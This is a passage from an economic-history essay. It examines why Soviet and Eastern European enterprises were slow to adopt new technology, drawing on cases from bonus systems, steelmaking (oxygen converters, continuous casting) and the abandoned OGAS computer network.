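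Bonuses alone don't seem to explain directors' caution. In the early 1960s bonuses were at their lowest since the war, which should have made directors bolder, but Granick calls those years a low point for Soviet industry. Directors may also have been cautious because output determined what they could pay their workers. By the late 1940s, the authorities had become much stricter about overspending of the wage fund, and the main way to raise workers' earnings was to raise output per worker. A factory that stopped production for long could therefore lose some of its best workers, and its managers could lose their bonuses.

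Granick also thinks that Soviet directors were good at introducing new technology in the 1930s, under much the same planning system. Industry copied foreign machines, modified them successfully and within a few years no longer needed to import many of them. Bonuses were small at the time, and a director's prospects depended on what superiors thought of the factory's work as a whole. Directors were promoted and demoted quickly. Of the heavy-industry directors who changed jobs between January 1934 and March 1937, and whose next post is known, 39 percent were demoted. A ministry that wanted a new product could promote the director who delivered it, even if output suffered.

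After the war, promotion slowed and demotion became rare. By 1962, most directors of Leningrad's leading enterprises had apparently held their posts for more than fifteen years. Because careers were so settled, the output bonus and the wage fund influenced directors' decisions more.

Granick offers this comparison as an opinion, and the success of the 1930s has other explanations. Much of the new equipment went into new factories, where installing it did not interrupt existing production. In the late 1930s, the penalty for failure could be death, so the period is a poor guide to what career incentives alone could achieve.

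### Prices and rewards that favoured trivial changes

Pricing rules rewarded factory directors more for slightly altering an old product than for developing a new one. Suppose a factory meets its annual output target of 100,000 roubles by making 1,000 pumps at 100 roubles each. The director adds a gauge that costs 2 roubles, registers the pump as a new product and obtains a price of 110 roubles. Making 1,000 pumps now fulfills 110 percent of the target. Schroeder reports that directors under pressure to produce something new often did this. Customers accepted these falsely "new" products because they had little choice and little reason to keep their investment costs down.

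A genuinely new product could lose money. Officials based its price on planned costs, and actual costs tended to be higher at first. The price of an old product stayed where officials had set it years before, even though experience had made it cheaper to produce. A new pump with a planned cost of 100 roubles might be priced at 115. If each pump in the first batches costs 130 to make, the factory loses 15 roubles on each one. An old pump, priced at 100 roubles when it cost 85 to make, may now cost 70 and earn a profit of 30. Cocks cites a Soviet specialist, Ivanov, who found that putting new equipment into production brought returns 55 percent lower, on average, than continuing with old products.

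Officials tried to correct this by setting prices in stages. A radically new product first received a temporary price that covered its planned cost plus a margin of 10 to 20 percent. A permanent price followed once the factory had paid off its start-up costs, and for some products officials scheduled further cuts to drive out obsolete models. In a competitive market, rival sellers force such cuts, but Soviet officials had to work them out product by product. Kaser, citing Berliner, says they had to set eight to nine million prices.

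A real innovation also took longer to get through the bureaucracy. *Organizing for Innovation in the 1970s* (Cocks 1978) reports that a new machine typically needed 25 approvals, and a system of 10 to 15 machines could need 400 to 500. Between 1960 and 1970, the Siberian branch of the Academy of Sciences proposed nearly 700 completed projects that industry did not introduce. About 40 percent became obsolete while waiting for approval.

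Rewards for individuals also favoured small improvements over large ones. Pinaeva and Salakhutdinova's *Material Incentives for Innovation and Rationalization in Soviet Enterprises* (2024) uses Soviet archives to study payments for "rationalisation proposals", small improvements that employees suggested for their own workplaces. Under the scale introduced in 1973, a proposal that saved 5,000 roubles a year earned its author 190 roubles, while ten proposals that saved 500 roubles each earned a total of 450. A tyre factory in Voronezh adopted a proposal that saved five roubles a year, although the minimum reward was ten.

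The state also paid bonuses to people who helped put an invention or proposal into use, and managers often took these without having helped. At one Moscow printing works, the director and the chief engineer received 100 roubles each in 1981 for assisting with three proposals. The savings from all three contributed only 20 roubles to the bonus fund.

Pinaeva and Salakhutdinova conclude that inventive workers gradually turned from major inventions to minor improvements. Their figures only partly support this. The average saving from an invention fell from 59,500 roubles in 1980 to 49,500 in 1989. But the average saving from a rationalisation proposal more than doubled between 1971 and 1989, so the minor improvements were not becoming more trivial, at least according to the recorded savings.

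### Why the reforms changed little

The Soviet government knew that enterprises avoided innovation, and it introduced major reforms in 1965, 1968, 1973 and 1979. The 1965 reform based managers' bonuses on sales and profitability, in the hope that they would look for better products and cheaper methods. It also let enterprises keep part of their profits in bonus and investment funds. But managers still had to meet planned figures, and a halt in production threatened sales and profits just as it had threatened output. The emphasis on profit gave them another reason to stay with old products, which were cheap to make and still carried high prices.

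Some Soviet commentators judged the reform by how much profits grew at enterprises that had moved to the new rules. *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, a Soviet text from the early years of the reform, called this measure inexact because only the most efficient enterprises had moved by then. Those enterprises would probably have outperformed the others anyway.

The 1968 reform put some research institutes and factories under a single management. The 1973 rules required each enterprise to raise the share of high-quality products, mostly new ones, in its output, and based bonuses partly on that share. They also allowed ministries to compensate enterprises for bonuses lost during a changeover. This compensation addressed the first-year loss in the example above but left the ratchet effect in place.

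By the late 1970s, the government was running about 30 special bonus schemes, several of them for new technology. Cocks reports Berliner's finding that, under plausible assumptions, such schemes would generally not make up for what a director lost on the main bonus. A rough calculation with partly invented figures shows why. The most important scheme set aside between 0.2 and 1 percent of a factory's wage fund, and the factory kept at most half of that. A factory with 1,000 workers and an annual wage fund of 1.8 million roubles could therefore give out at most 9,000 roubles a year. If it had 60 managers and engineers, each with a salary of 2,400 roubles and a bonus of 31 percent of salary, they would together lose about 44,600 roubles when the factory missed its target. A changeover that made a miss 35 percentage points more likely would therefore cost them about 15,600 roubles on average.

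The special payments for innovation went only to people who had worked on the project, while a missed target reduced everybody's bonus. Colleagues who had no part in the project therefore had good reason to oppose it. The rules also capped each person's total bonuses at roughly the level of basic salary, so even a very successful innovation could not make a director rich.

Granick thinks the reformers achieved one of their aims. Before 1965, output outweighed everything else. Afterwards, the ministry could give fixed weights to several measures, such as sales, quality and the use of inputs, and directors adjusted their efforts accordingly. But nobody found a good way to measure innovation in advance, so as bonuses grew, directors had more reason to concentrate on what the ministry could count. East German officials had more freedom to judge an enterprise's performance afterwards, and Granick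 regrets that Soviet officials rejected this approach.

The government also tried to weaken the ratchet effect by fixing targets for five years at a time. Granick found that in 1971–75 the ministries' five-year plans had no independent effect on their annual targets. There is no serious evidence that individual enterprises had stable five-year plans, so directors had little reason to believe that their targets would not change. The 1979 decree required ministries and enterprises to finance themselves, but it met stiff opposition and took effect only in part. Schroeder suggests that the constant rule changes may even have made directors more cautious.

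Some organisations did want new methods. In 1966 a few young scientists in Novosibirsk founded Fakel ("Torch"), which hired specialists in their spare time to solve technical problems for paying clients. It had no state budget or offices and operated from a university dormitory. By June 1970 it had received 3.5 million roubles from 263 contracts, and its work had allegedly saved ten times that amount. It closed in May 1971 after strong attacks. Because such firms had been efficient, Cocks attributes the hostility towards them to ideology and politics.

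Factories could also be eager to adopt a new technology when its advantages were large and obvious. A Soviet report that Cocks quotes describes enterprises trying to speed up the official schedule for installing automated ceramic tile lines. The report came from the Soviet side of a joint project with the United States and may have presented the case favourably. Still, new technology did reach Soviet factories. Berliner (1992), in *Reconstructing the Soviet Planned Economy*, points out that the University of Birmingham study found no evidence that the technology gap with the West widened between 1956 and 1976. Western technology was advancing quickly in those years, so Soviet technology must have advanced substantially too, even if it fell further behind in computers and a few other fields.

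### Two inventions from Eastern Europe

Kornai's *Innovation and Dynamism* describes two inventors whose working products state industry failed to exploit. One, the Polish engineer Jacek Karpiński, invented the first minicomputer in the early 1970s, according to Kornai, but could not bring it into wide use under socialism and later emigrated.

Karpiński's computer, the K-202, came after American minicomputers such as Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-8, sold since 1965, and Data General's Nova, launched in 1969. But it was fast and compact for its time, and two British companies were partners in the project. Karpiński's team built about thirty machines before the Polish authorities ended production in 1973.

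Of the state producers, Elwro in Wrocław, which made Poland's Odra computers, had the most to lose. It was also due to build machines for Ryad, a family of IBM-compatible computers that the Soviet bloc was developing jointly. The K-202 was compatible with neither line and could have drawn money and customers away from both. This rivalry is the usual explanation for the decision, and it would make this a case of blocking. But officials also had more ordinary reasons to refuse. The K-202 depended on Western components, which Poland had to buy with scarce foreign currency, and its reliability was in doubt. A state factory later produced several hundred Mera-400 minicomputers based on the K-202's design, so officials evidently did not object to minicomputers as such, though they may have objected to an outsider making them.

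Kornai also describes Marcell Jánosi, a Hungarian engineer who showed industrial leaders a working floppy disk in 1974. By Kornai's account, they refused to risk mass production and worldwide marketing, and did not support extending the patent. Jánosi could not sell the invention on his own, and a Japanese company later reinvented it.

This story also needs a correction, because IBM had introduced the floppy disk in 1971. IBM's disk was eight inches across and had a flexible cover. Jánosi's was about three inches across and had a hard plastic case, like the disks that Japanese companies brought out in the early 1980s, though the resemblance does not prove that they copied his.

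Jánosi worked for BRG, a state factory in Budapest that made tape recorders. BRG had no competing disk to protect, so its refusal to mass-produce the disk looks more like reluctance to take risks than blocking. It already had a business in tape recorders, and mass-producing the disk would have required it to invest in a new production line and find customers abroad.

The Soviet bonus system cannot explain this reluctance, because Hungary's 1968 reform had abolished compulsory targets, made an enterprise's success depend on profit and allowed them to trade abroad. Yet Schroeder reports that the reform had brought no technological breakthrough after a dozen years. Planners still had a large say in research and investment, and enterprises still put more effort into bargaining with government agencies than into finding customers. BRG's managers did not own the factory and would have gained little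 from the disk even if it had sold worldwide.

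## Soviet steelmaking, from early leader to late adopter

BRG never mass-produced Jánosi's disk, so nobody can say how quickly a planned economy would have spread it. Steelmaking better shows how new technology spread. Soviet steelworks were among the first in the world to use two major new processes, the oxygen converter and continuous casting, and both were in industrial use there in the 1950s. Thirty years later, most Soviet steel was still made with the older types of furnace and mould.

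### What the new processes replaced

Steelmakers burn off most of the carbon in molten iron from a blast furnace. In the first half of the twentieth century they usually did this in an open-hearth furnace, a wide, shallow brick bath with flames passing over the metal. One batch took many hours. In an oxygen converter, a lance blows pure oxygen down into a pot of molten iron. The burning carbon supplies the heat, so the converter needs no fuel, and the blow takes about twenty minutes. The open hearth's one lasting advantage is that it can melt a great deal of scrap, which can make up only about a quarter of a converter's charge.

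The steel then has to be cast. In the old method, workers poured it into moulds, let it set into ingots, stripped off the moulds, reheated the ingots and rolled them into slabs or bars in a primary mill. They also cut off the faulty ends. In continuous casting, the steel flows into a water-cooled mould with no bottom. A solid skin forms, rollers draw the strand out from below, and cutters divide it into slabs. A plant that casts this way doesn't need ingot moulds, the reheating step or a primary mill.

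Astrov (1963), who directed the continuous casting laboratory of the main Soviet research institute for iron and steel, put the metal lost in trimming at 3 to 5 percent with continuous casting. Ingot casting commonly lost about 15 percent, so a works that switched could get roughly ten more tons of usable steel from every hundred it melted. But continuous casting needed purer steel, because the metal set too fast for slag to float out, and tighter temperature control. If the steel was too cool, the works had trouble casting the whole batch, while overheated steel formed such a thin skin that liquid metal could fall straight through the mould.

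### An early start

In 1936 the Soviet engineer N. I. Mozgovoy blew oxygen into molten iron from above, in a unit that held one tonne. A larger research programme began in 1946 under the metallurgist Ivan Bardin. But Soviet industry lacked cheap oxygen, and an Austrian works was the first to make steel commercially by this method, in 1952. The first Soviet converter plant opened only four years later, in 1956.

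The Soviet lead in continuous casting was clearer. By 1963, about 60 plants in 22 countries were using or testing the process, according to Astrov. They had cast about 2 million tons of steel in 1962, roughly half of it in the Soviet Union. The steelworks at Novolipetsk, south of Moscow, was the world's first to cast all its steel continuously. The CIA's *Soviet Efforts To Modernize Steel Production* (1984) calls the Soviet Union one of the world's leaders in the technology and reports that it had sold equipment and know-how to companies in more than 30 countries, including Kobe Steel in Japan.

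The Soviet Union made half the world's continuously cast steel in 1962, but the technology was still little used anywhere. Soviet plants cast a million tons this way, little more than 1 percent of the about 76 million tons of steel the country made that year.

### How far continuous casting spread

Kornai gives the percentage of each country's steel that was continuously cast in three later years.

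| Country | 1970 | 1980 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 4 | 11 | 16 |
| United States | 4 | 20 | 58 |
| Japan | 6 | 59 | 93 |

In 1970, the Soviet Union cast about the same share of its steel continuously as the United States, and close to the share in Japan. It kept installing casting machines after that, and its continuously cast tonnage grew several times over, but Japan converted almost its whole industry in the same period.

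A large part of the Soviet Union's continuously cast steel came from one plant, Novolipetsk, which made about 9 million tons of steel a year in the early 1980s. If it still cast all of its steel continuously, it accounted for roughly half of the national total. Ronald Amann, Julian Cooper and R. W. Davies, who edited the University of Birmingham study of Soviet technology, found that in other industries too, the Soviet Union tended to be closer to the West in building a first plant than in spreading the process afterwards.

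Planned economies also differed a lot. Hungary cast 56 percent of its steel continuously in 1987, almost the same share as the United States. Its 1968 reform may not explain this, because East Germany kept its compulsory targets and was doing just as well in the early 1970s. Tarr (1980), in *On the Explanation of the Efficient Diffusion of Technology Across Nations*, compared the growth of continuous casting between 1969 and 1974 with the growth of total steel output. The ratio was about 35 percent in both Hungary and East Germany, 12 percent in the Soviet Union, about 2 percent in Poland and Czechoslovakia, and zero in Bulgaria and Romania. Hungary's steel industry was also small, so a few machines could change the national figure, while the Soviet Union would have needed dozens of new plants to match Hungary's share.

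Members of the Soviet bloc founded Intermetall in 1964 to cooperate on steel, and it might have spread the Hungarian or Soviet experience. But Inventing Europe's *Going global*, an online history of technology, describes its success in sharing technology as limited.

### Why works kept the old equipment

Soviet leaders wanted more steel every year. Output rose by about 4 million tons a year in the 1950s and 5 million a year from 1960 to 1975, and it never fell during that time. The main figure in the plan was tons of crude steel, which officials measured before the losses in rolling and trimming. A steelworks that melted a million tons would report a million tons whether 850,000 or 950,000 of them ended up as usable slabs. Continuous casting's chief saving was in reducing those later losses, so it did not help the furnace shop meet its target.

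The casting machine could hurt that target, though. When a machine broke down, the furnace had to wait or the crew had to find somewhere else to pour the steel, whereas ingot moulds had no machinery to break down. Works also had targets for rolled steel, and the extra metal counted toward those, at least until the ratchet effect raised the next year's target.

By the CIA's figures, the Soviet Union made 153 million tons of crude steel in 1983 and 107 million tons of rolled steel, or 70 percent. The United States got 61 million tons of mill products from 76 million tons of crude steel, or 80 percent, which suggests that the Soviet Union wasted more of its metal. The two countries may not have counted products in the same way, and casting methods can explain only a small part of the difference, since most American steel was still cast in ingots too. But if continuous casting saves ten tons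 in a hundred, extending it to all Soviet steel would have added around 13 million tons of usable metal a year with no new furnaces.

Replacing a furnace also meant losing its output during the rebuilding. Soviet engineers had enlarged their open hearths and fed them with oxygen, and the biggest held 900 tons. If an open-hearth shop making 3 million tons a year took two years to rebuild with converters, the ministry would have to find 6 million tons of steel elsewhere or report a fall in output. It could avoid this by building a converter shop on empty ground, but then it would have a use for the steel from both shops. The ministry therefore tended to add converters and keep the old furnaces. In the late 1980s, open hearths still made more than half of Soviet steel.

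This also held back continuous casting. A casting machine works best with a steady supply of ladles, so converters, which finish a batch every hour or less, suit it much better than open hearths do. The machine was easiest to install in a new works designed around it, because in an old one engineers had to fit it into a crowded building that was still making steel.

One ministry ran the steelworks and another built heavy machinery, including casting machines, so the people who could make more of them got no credit for the metal the machines would save. The steel ministry needed foreign currency to buy casting machines elsewhere. The CIA reports that some functions of the Soviet-made machines at Novolipetsk were poorly designed, which spoiled the surface of the steel, although newer machines did better.

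The CIA blames the industry's troubles mainly on too little past investment, from the mines to the finishing mills. Underinvestment helps explain why the ministry did not rebuild old works, but it can't explain a preference for old technology in new works. A converter shop cost less to build than an open-hearth shop of the same capacity, and a works with continuous casting could avoid the cost of a primary mill.

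### When it pays to keep an old furnace

Replacing old furnaces slowly sometimes makes economic sense. A steelmaker has already paid for the old furnace and can't get the money back, so only its running cost matters, while a new furnace also has to earn back its purchase price. Suppose an open hearth costs $55 per ton of steel to run and $12 per ton to build, spread over its life, while a converter costs $50 to run and $9 to build. A firm that needs more capacity should choose the converter, at $59 a ton against $67. But if it already has a sound open hearth, it should keep running it at $55 a ton until age and repairs push that cost above $59.

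Economists also argued over this point in the United States, where no ministry was involved. In 1966 Walter Adams and Joel Dirlam accused the big American steel firms of being slow to adopt the converter. David Dilley and David McBride of U.S. Steel replied that converters were a good choice for new plants but did not justify scrapping modern open hearths. Tarr, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, largely agreed with them.

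The figures that Tarr cites show how weak the case for early scrapping could be. By one estimate, in 1968 dollars, a converter saved at most $1.10 a ton in running costs and took $18 of investment per ton of yearly capacity. If it lasted twenty years, it would save $22 in all, a return of about 2 percent a year. Where scrap was cheap, the converter could even cost $7 a ton more to run. (Soviet planners could hardly plead cheap scrap, which the CIA lists among the materials in short supply there.)

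Tarr concludes that nobody should have built a new open hearth after 1956, yet the Soviet plan for 1959–65 gave 79 percent of new steelmaking capacity to open hearths. The argument about old furnaces doesn't justify this, because the planned furnaces had not been built yet.

The planners had some excuse for favouring the open hearth, because they drew up the plan in the late 1950s, before the converter had fully proved itself commercially. Soviet industry was still short of oxygen, and early converters made only a narrow range of steels. But good advice was available from a United Nations steel committee, which advised against any new open hearths in 1959 and again in 1962. Its Soviet representative, A. F. Myrtsymov, criticised the plan in the Soviet trade journal *Stal* in January 1961, and a debate with defenders of the open hearth went on there for years. Tarr later tried to arrange an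 interview with Myrtsymov in Moscow and was told that no such person existed. Khrushchev also took the converter's side at the Party congress of 1961, saying that every million tons of converter capacity would save six million roubles of investment.

The episode shows how far up the hierarchy a technical choice had to go. In a market economy, a firm that believed Myrtsymov could have bought a converter while its rivals went on building open hearths. The country's leader was pushing the new technology, so this does not look like blocking from the top. There is also no sign in the debate of a ministry defending jobs, although planners at British Steel, a state-owned company, told Tarr that opposition from workers was a severe problem for them.

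Qian and Xu's theory that central committees reject good projects because they can't tell them from bad ones doesn't explain the Soviet delay in adopting the converter. Steelmaking was a civilian industry with well-understood science, and Soviet steelmakers did well at the research stage, as the theory would predict. But the economics of the converter were in published reports by 1962, so a committee's ignorance of whether the process worked can't have caused the later delay.

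### How much of the lag was due to old furnaces?

Tarr tried to separate sensible delay from bad decisions by calculating the growth in a country's converter output as a percentage of the growth in its total steel output. A country that used converters for all its expansion and replaced nothing would score 100. One that used them to expand by 2 million tons and to replace 5 million tons of old capacity would score 350. The Soviet Union scored about 9 for 1956–64 and 54 for 1964–74. Japan scored almost exactly 100 in the second period. The United States had the highest score in both periods, 132 and 356, even though its critics thought it was falling behind.

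The American score somewhat overstates how well the firms adopted new technology. Tarr had no good figures for capacity and used output in peak years, so an open hearth that a firm built in 1957 and left idle in 1964 would not count against it. American output also grew slowly, which raises the score by making the divisor small. The Soviet score is harder to explain away, because a fast-growing industry has many chances to buy new equipment without scrapping anything.

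Soviet steel output rose from about 65 million tons in 1960 to 116 million in 1970. By a rough calculation, if converters had supplied the whole increase, they would have made at least 44 percent of Soviet steel in 1970, even with every old furnace still running. They made 17 percent, while American works made nearly half their steel in converters. Some of the Soviet increase came from electric furnaces, and some from enlarging and speeding up existing open hearths, which may have been a cheap way to get more steel. Even so, old furnaces alone can't account for a shortfall this large.

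Tarr also compared up to 28 countries statistically to see whether state ownership or central planning was to blame. For 1956–64 the answer was planning, as planned economies scored about 50 points lower than other countries with the same degree of state ownership. For 1964–74 state ownership had a strong effect and planning had no measurable additional effect, although the average score was 33 in planned economies and 100 elsewhere. For continuous casting, Tarr could not separate the two effects with the available data.

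The result for 1964–74 depends heavily on five countries with little or no state ownership, including the United States, that were replacing old furnaces on a large scale. Tarr suggests that planning might have mattered more if the figures had left out replacement. Austria is another reason to be cautious about blaming state ownership. The state controlled 98 percent of Austrian steelmaking in 1956, yet Austria was the first country to use the oxygen converter commercially, and its score was close to 100 in both periods.

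### Bigger open hearths in Czechoslovakia

Czechoslovakia already had a substantial steel industry when the communists took power in 1948, which makes it possible to ask what planning changed. Nielsen, in *The Czechoslovak steel industry in a comparative perspective*, followed the industry over 130 years. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach their limit. Nielsen fitted such a curve to each steel process and measured how long the process took to go from 10 to 90 percent of its limit. Czechoslovakia generally started late and then caught up fast, like other countries outside the original industrial core, but it did not follow this pattern with the oxygen converter.

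Nielsen attributes this to lock-in, in which past investment in one technology makes it hard to leave. While other countries were closing their open hearths, Czechoslovakia was increasing the average size and efficiency of its own. Each improvement made the old furnaces cheaper to run, which weakened the case for replacing them with converters. Managers could therefore end up with the wrong kind of steelworks even if each of their decisions was sensible at the time.

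Late adoption reduced energy efficiency less than one might expect. Nielsen compared steel output with energy use in a group of countries and found Czechoslovakia only about 20 percent behind the best. The gap narrowed between 1960 and 1973. In another paper, which covers iron as well as steel, Nielsen (2015) found that the country reached the most efficient group in the 1970s and 1980s. Inventing Europe, by contrast, says that Eastern Europe used far more energy per ton than the West. That may be true of the region as a whole, but Nielsen's measurements are better evidence for Czechoslovakia.

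Nielsen found no major effect of the change of regime on the industry, though some of the lag could be due to planners' habit of expanding output by adding more of the same equipment. However, energy is only one cost, and an open hearth that burns fuel efficiently may still need more workers and repairs than a converter. The comparison also does not cover the quality of the steel.

### Continuous casting after 1980

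Old equipment was a reasonable excuse for slow progress in continuous casting during the 1970s. Tarr notes that it could pay to replace some ingot equipment early, but that casting machines could not yet handle some common types of steel, perhaps as much as half of American carbon steel. Private firms in the United States, which had no plan targets, were also slow to adopt the technology. In 1980 the country continuously cast 20 percent of its steel, which was closer to the Soviet share than to Japan's.

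Over the next seven years, the share of steel cast continuously rose by 38 percentage points in the United States and by 5 in the Soviet Union. By 1987 Japan was casting 93 percent of its steel this way, so technical obstacles could no longer justify a Soviet share of 16 percent.

Plant closures explain some of the rise in continuous casting's share of American steel output. Total output fell from about 101 million tons in 1980 to 81 million in 1987, and when a firm shuts an old ingot shop, the share of continuous casting goes up even if nobody buys a new machine. But closures alone would have raised the share only from 20 to about 25 percent. The rest of the rise came from new machines. The big companies had to modernise or shrink because they were losing customers to foreign producers and to minimills, small firms that melted scrap in electric furnaces and cast it continuously.

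Soviet works faced neither danger. The state made up for the poor quality and limited range of their products by importing steel, spending more than $5 billion on rolled steel and pipe in 1982, up from about $600 million in 1970. It also bought Western equipment for a few large projects, including a new complex at Oskol, south of Moscow, with casting machines that West German firms were to build to Soviet designs. By 1984 the complex was several years late, partly because the authorities had sent its construction workers to prepare for the 1980 Olympic Games. Many of the parts had gone into storage on arrival.

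## The Soviet computer network and computers in factories

A computer that tracks a steelworks' production, unlike a casting machine, changes who can find out what the works is doing. This mattered a great deal under central planning, because directors bargained with their ministries over plan targets and supplies, and ministries bargained with Gosplan. In both cases the subordinate usually knew more than the superior about what was actually happening.

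Starting in 1959, Soviet scientists proposed a national computer network that would have let planners monitor every large factory. The Soviet Union never built the network, but it spent billions of roubles putting thousands of separate computer systems into factories. Most of the systems meant for managers did little more than speed up bookkeeping.

### From forbidden theory to state programme

The Soviet press spent the early 1950s attacking cybernetics as a capitalist pseudo-science. *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Gerovitch 2015) describes critics who had not read the books they denounced, and military engineers who built computers in secret and avoided suspicious words such as "computer memory". The attacks faded after Stalin's death. In 1955 a leading philosophy journal that had condemned cybernetics published a defence of it by three specialists in military computing,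 and in 1961 the Party programme called the field crucial to building communism. In 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, warned that self-teaching computers might be running whole Soviet industries by 1970.

Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer who had co-signed the 1955 article, proposed a national computer network in 1959. *A lost cyber utopia* (2020), a blog article, says it would have linked computers at large factories and government agencies. Kitov wanted civilian planners to share the armed forces' computing centres, so the military would have lost its exclusive use of scarce machines. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not support the proposal, and a Defence Ministry commission rejected it. Kitov lost his Party membership and his post.

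Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, began work on a larger plan in 1962. It became known as OGAS, from the Russian initials for an all-state automated system. The plan called for three tiers: a main centre in Moscow, about 200 centres in large cities and some 20,000 local ones.

If a tractor factory in Minsk ran short of bearings under the existing system, news of the shortage might reach planners in Moscow weeks later, hidden in a printed total. Under OGAS, the factory's computer would record the shortage the same day, the regional centre would look for spare bearings nearby, and planners in Moscow would change the supply plan if there were none. The state would still decide what everyone produced, but it would do so faster and with better information.

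This made computers attractive to leaders who wanted results without giving up control. *Technology and Decision Making (1980)*, an article in an American journal of Slavic studies, calls OGAS the technological alternative to the failed economic reforms of 1965. Glushkov estimated that OGAS would cost about 20 billion roubles over fifteen years. According to the P2P Foundation's wiki article *OGAS*, he expected savings of five times the investment.

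### What each body stood to lose

In 1963 the Party and government approved trials of computers in enterprises and plans for a state network of computer centres. Designers worked on the network from 1964 to 1966, but the computers it needed did not exist. Meanwhile, the Central Statistical Administration and Gosplan fought over who would run it. An outside contractor recounted these events for the CIA in *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987).

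The Statistical Administration collected figures from the whole economy, and since 1960 it had been setting up stations with punch-card machines in every major city and region. A network that sent data straight from factories to Gosplan would have left the agency with little to do. If the agency had run the network itself, everyone else would have depended on the agency.

Gosplan had the opposite worry, that its planners would have needed a rival's permission to see the figures they planned with. They also had reason to distrust mathematicians who offered to calculate the best plan by computer. Safronov, in *Academy of Sciences and New Approaches to Economic Planning in the USSR*, traces new planning methods of the late 1950s to a struggle between Gosplan and academic institutes for influence over economic policy. Scientists who proposed networks were therefore also competing for power, whatever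 else they wanted.

A computer network would have ended the industrial ministries' privileged access to information about their own enterprises. While that information travelled in standard reports, outsiders could see only what the reports contained. The CIA study points out that a network might give Gosplan, the finance ministry and regional Party committees direct access to a factory's data. Gerovitch compares the ministries to separate fiefdoms that did not want to share information or decisions. Each ministry built its own system, incompatible with the others.

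The Ministry of Finance relied on enterprises' bookkeeping to check how they used money, and a network under the Statistical Administration would have given that rival agency the same figures. *The Soviet InterNyet*, an essay published by the Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development, adds that Glushkov may even have wanted electronic currency, which would have intruded further on the ministry's work. The ministry would also have had to fund the project.

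On 1 October 1970 Glushkov went to the Kremlin to ask the Politburo for funds. Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, was in Cairo for the funeral of Egypt's President Nasser, and by Glushkov's account the Party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, was away too. Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, opposed the plan, and the Politburo refused the money.

The Party congress of 1971 endorsed a reduced version. According to the CIA study, the congress adopted OGAS, which absorbed the earlier plan for a network of computer centres. According to the wiki article, it endorsed only the expansion of local systems. Both can be right if the congress approved the network as a distant goal but funded separate systems, as happened over the next fifteen years.

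The state did not save much by not building the network. The CIA study puts spending on computer systems for management and production at 1 billion roubles in 1966–70, 3 to 5 billion in 1971–75, 6 billion in 1976–80 and a planned 11 billion in 1981–85. The total of 21 to 23 billion is about what Glushkov had said the whole network would cost. The two sums may not cover the same things, but a general shortage of money for computers cannot explain why the network was never built.

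### Glushkov's memories and the archives

Much of the detail about the Politburo meeting comes from Glushkov. He dictated his recollections in 1982, shortly before he died, and his colleague Boris Malinovsky later published them. *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (Malinovsky 2010) mixes technical history with memoir.

According to Glushkov, Garbuzov described a poultry farm near Minsk where a computer controlled music and lights to make the hens lay more eggs. Garbuzov said the country should automate its poultry farms first and think about a national system afterwards. Glushkov also recalled that the plan had included a new state committee for management, and that Garbuzov had warned Kosygin that the Party would use this committee to check how well Kosygin's government ran the economy.

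If that is true, Kosygin turned against a useful technology because it threatened his authority, which is a clear case of the political replacement effect one level below the top. But Glushkov was describing an argument he had lost more than eleven years before, and he knew of the warning to Kosygin only at second hand. The refusal of funds is much better established than Garbuzov's reasons for it.

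Historians who blame politics have evidence beyond this one meeting. Gerovitch (2008), in *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network*, follows several proposals through the Party and government over two decades and looks at how officials, computer specialists, liberal economists and other groups reshaped them. He argues that proposals that seemed purely technical were also about power. He writes that the scientists wanted to reform the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined".

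*How Not to Network a Nation* (Peters, 2016) draws on Moscow archives to compare Soviet attempts to build a computer network with ARPANET, the American research network that went online in 1969. Peters argues that ARPANET succeeded because of well-managed state subsidies and cooperation among researchers, while the Soviet attempts failed because institutions competed with one another and no authority effectively regulated that competition.

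The comparison needs some care, because ARPANET connected a few research computers and nobody expected it to manage American industry. No Western country had anything like OGAS in 1970 either. Gilbey (2016), a computer scientist who reviewed the book, notes that ARPANET was far from typical of Western civilian computing, and that incompatible systems held back commercial networks in the West until the 1980s.

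In *The Gosplan Automated Planning System as a Necessary Step* (2019), the Russian historian Alexey Safronov used the state economic archive and interviews with former heads of Gosplan's computing centre to correct the story of officials who feared computers. He found that Gosplan built its own planning system partly as a tactic. Other bodies had no say in the design of an internal system, and once it was running, Gosplan could point to the results and insist that everyone else connect to it. That would have put Gosplan at the centre of OGAS. The interviews have their own bias, since these men had worked for the winning side, but the system did exist, so it is wrong to say that nothing came of the plans.

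In *Bureaucratic and Technological Limitations of Computerization of Planning in the USSR*, Safronov (2022) uses archival documents to identify obstacles to computerising planning: weak hardware and software, distrust among older planners, the difficulty of turning planning into a set of calculations, and the need for alliances with other departments. He concludes that the bureaucracy did not oppose computerisation as such. Each participant interpreted the idea to suit itself and tried to lead the work, but nobody had the authority to make the others follow.

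This is a smaller correction to Gerovitch and Peters than it seems, because they also describe rival agencies. But it does rule out the simpler story that officials stopped the computer because they understood the threat it posed to them. The Statistical Administration and Gosplan each wanted a network that it would run itself. Each could obstruct the other's version, which was enough to block a single national system even though no important body opposed having one. The top leaders could have chosen between the two agencies but did not.

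### Computers in the factory

The 1971 congress's money went largely into management systems and process-control systems. Management systems handle a factory's plans, stocks, production schedules and accounts. Process-control systems run equipment, for example by reading the temperature in a chemical reactor and adjusting the valves.

By the end of 1985, Soviet organisations had installed 3,672 management systems, enough for 8.4 percent of the country's roughly 44,000 industrial enterprises. About a third of factories with more than 500 employees had one. According to the CIA study, the official count probably included some systems that barely worked.

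Few computer systems changed how managers ran their factories. In a 1984 survey in Lithuania, more than 70 percent of the tasks done by computer were routine work, essentially accounting. Many factories kept separate files for stocks, production and wages, as their clerks had done on paper, and printed the same reports as before. Some reported needing fewer staff, while others found that half-automated procedures took more work than the old ones.

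Installing a computer disrupted a factory much as a new production line did, and likewise put the director's bonus at risk. It also threatened the director's control of what the factory reported. Directors hid spare capacity so that the ministry would not raise their targets, asked for more materials than they needed, and sometimes reported part of next month's output as this month's. They also paid workers who had nothing to do because supplies were late. With paper records, an inspector might never notice these practices, and a director who was caught could blame a clerk's error in arithmetic.

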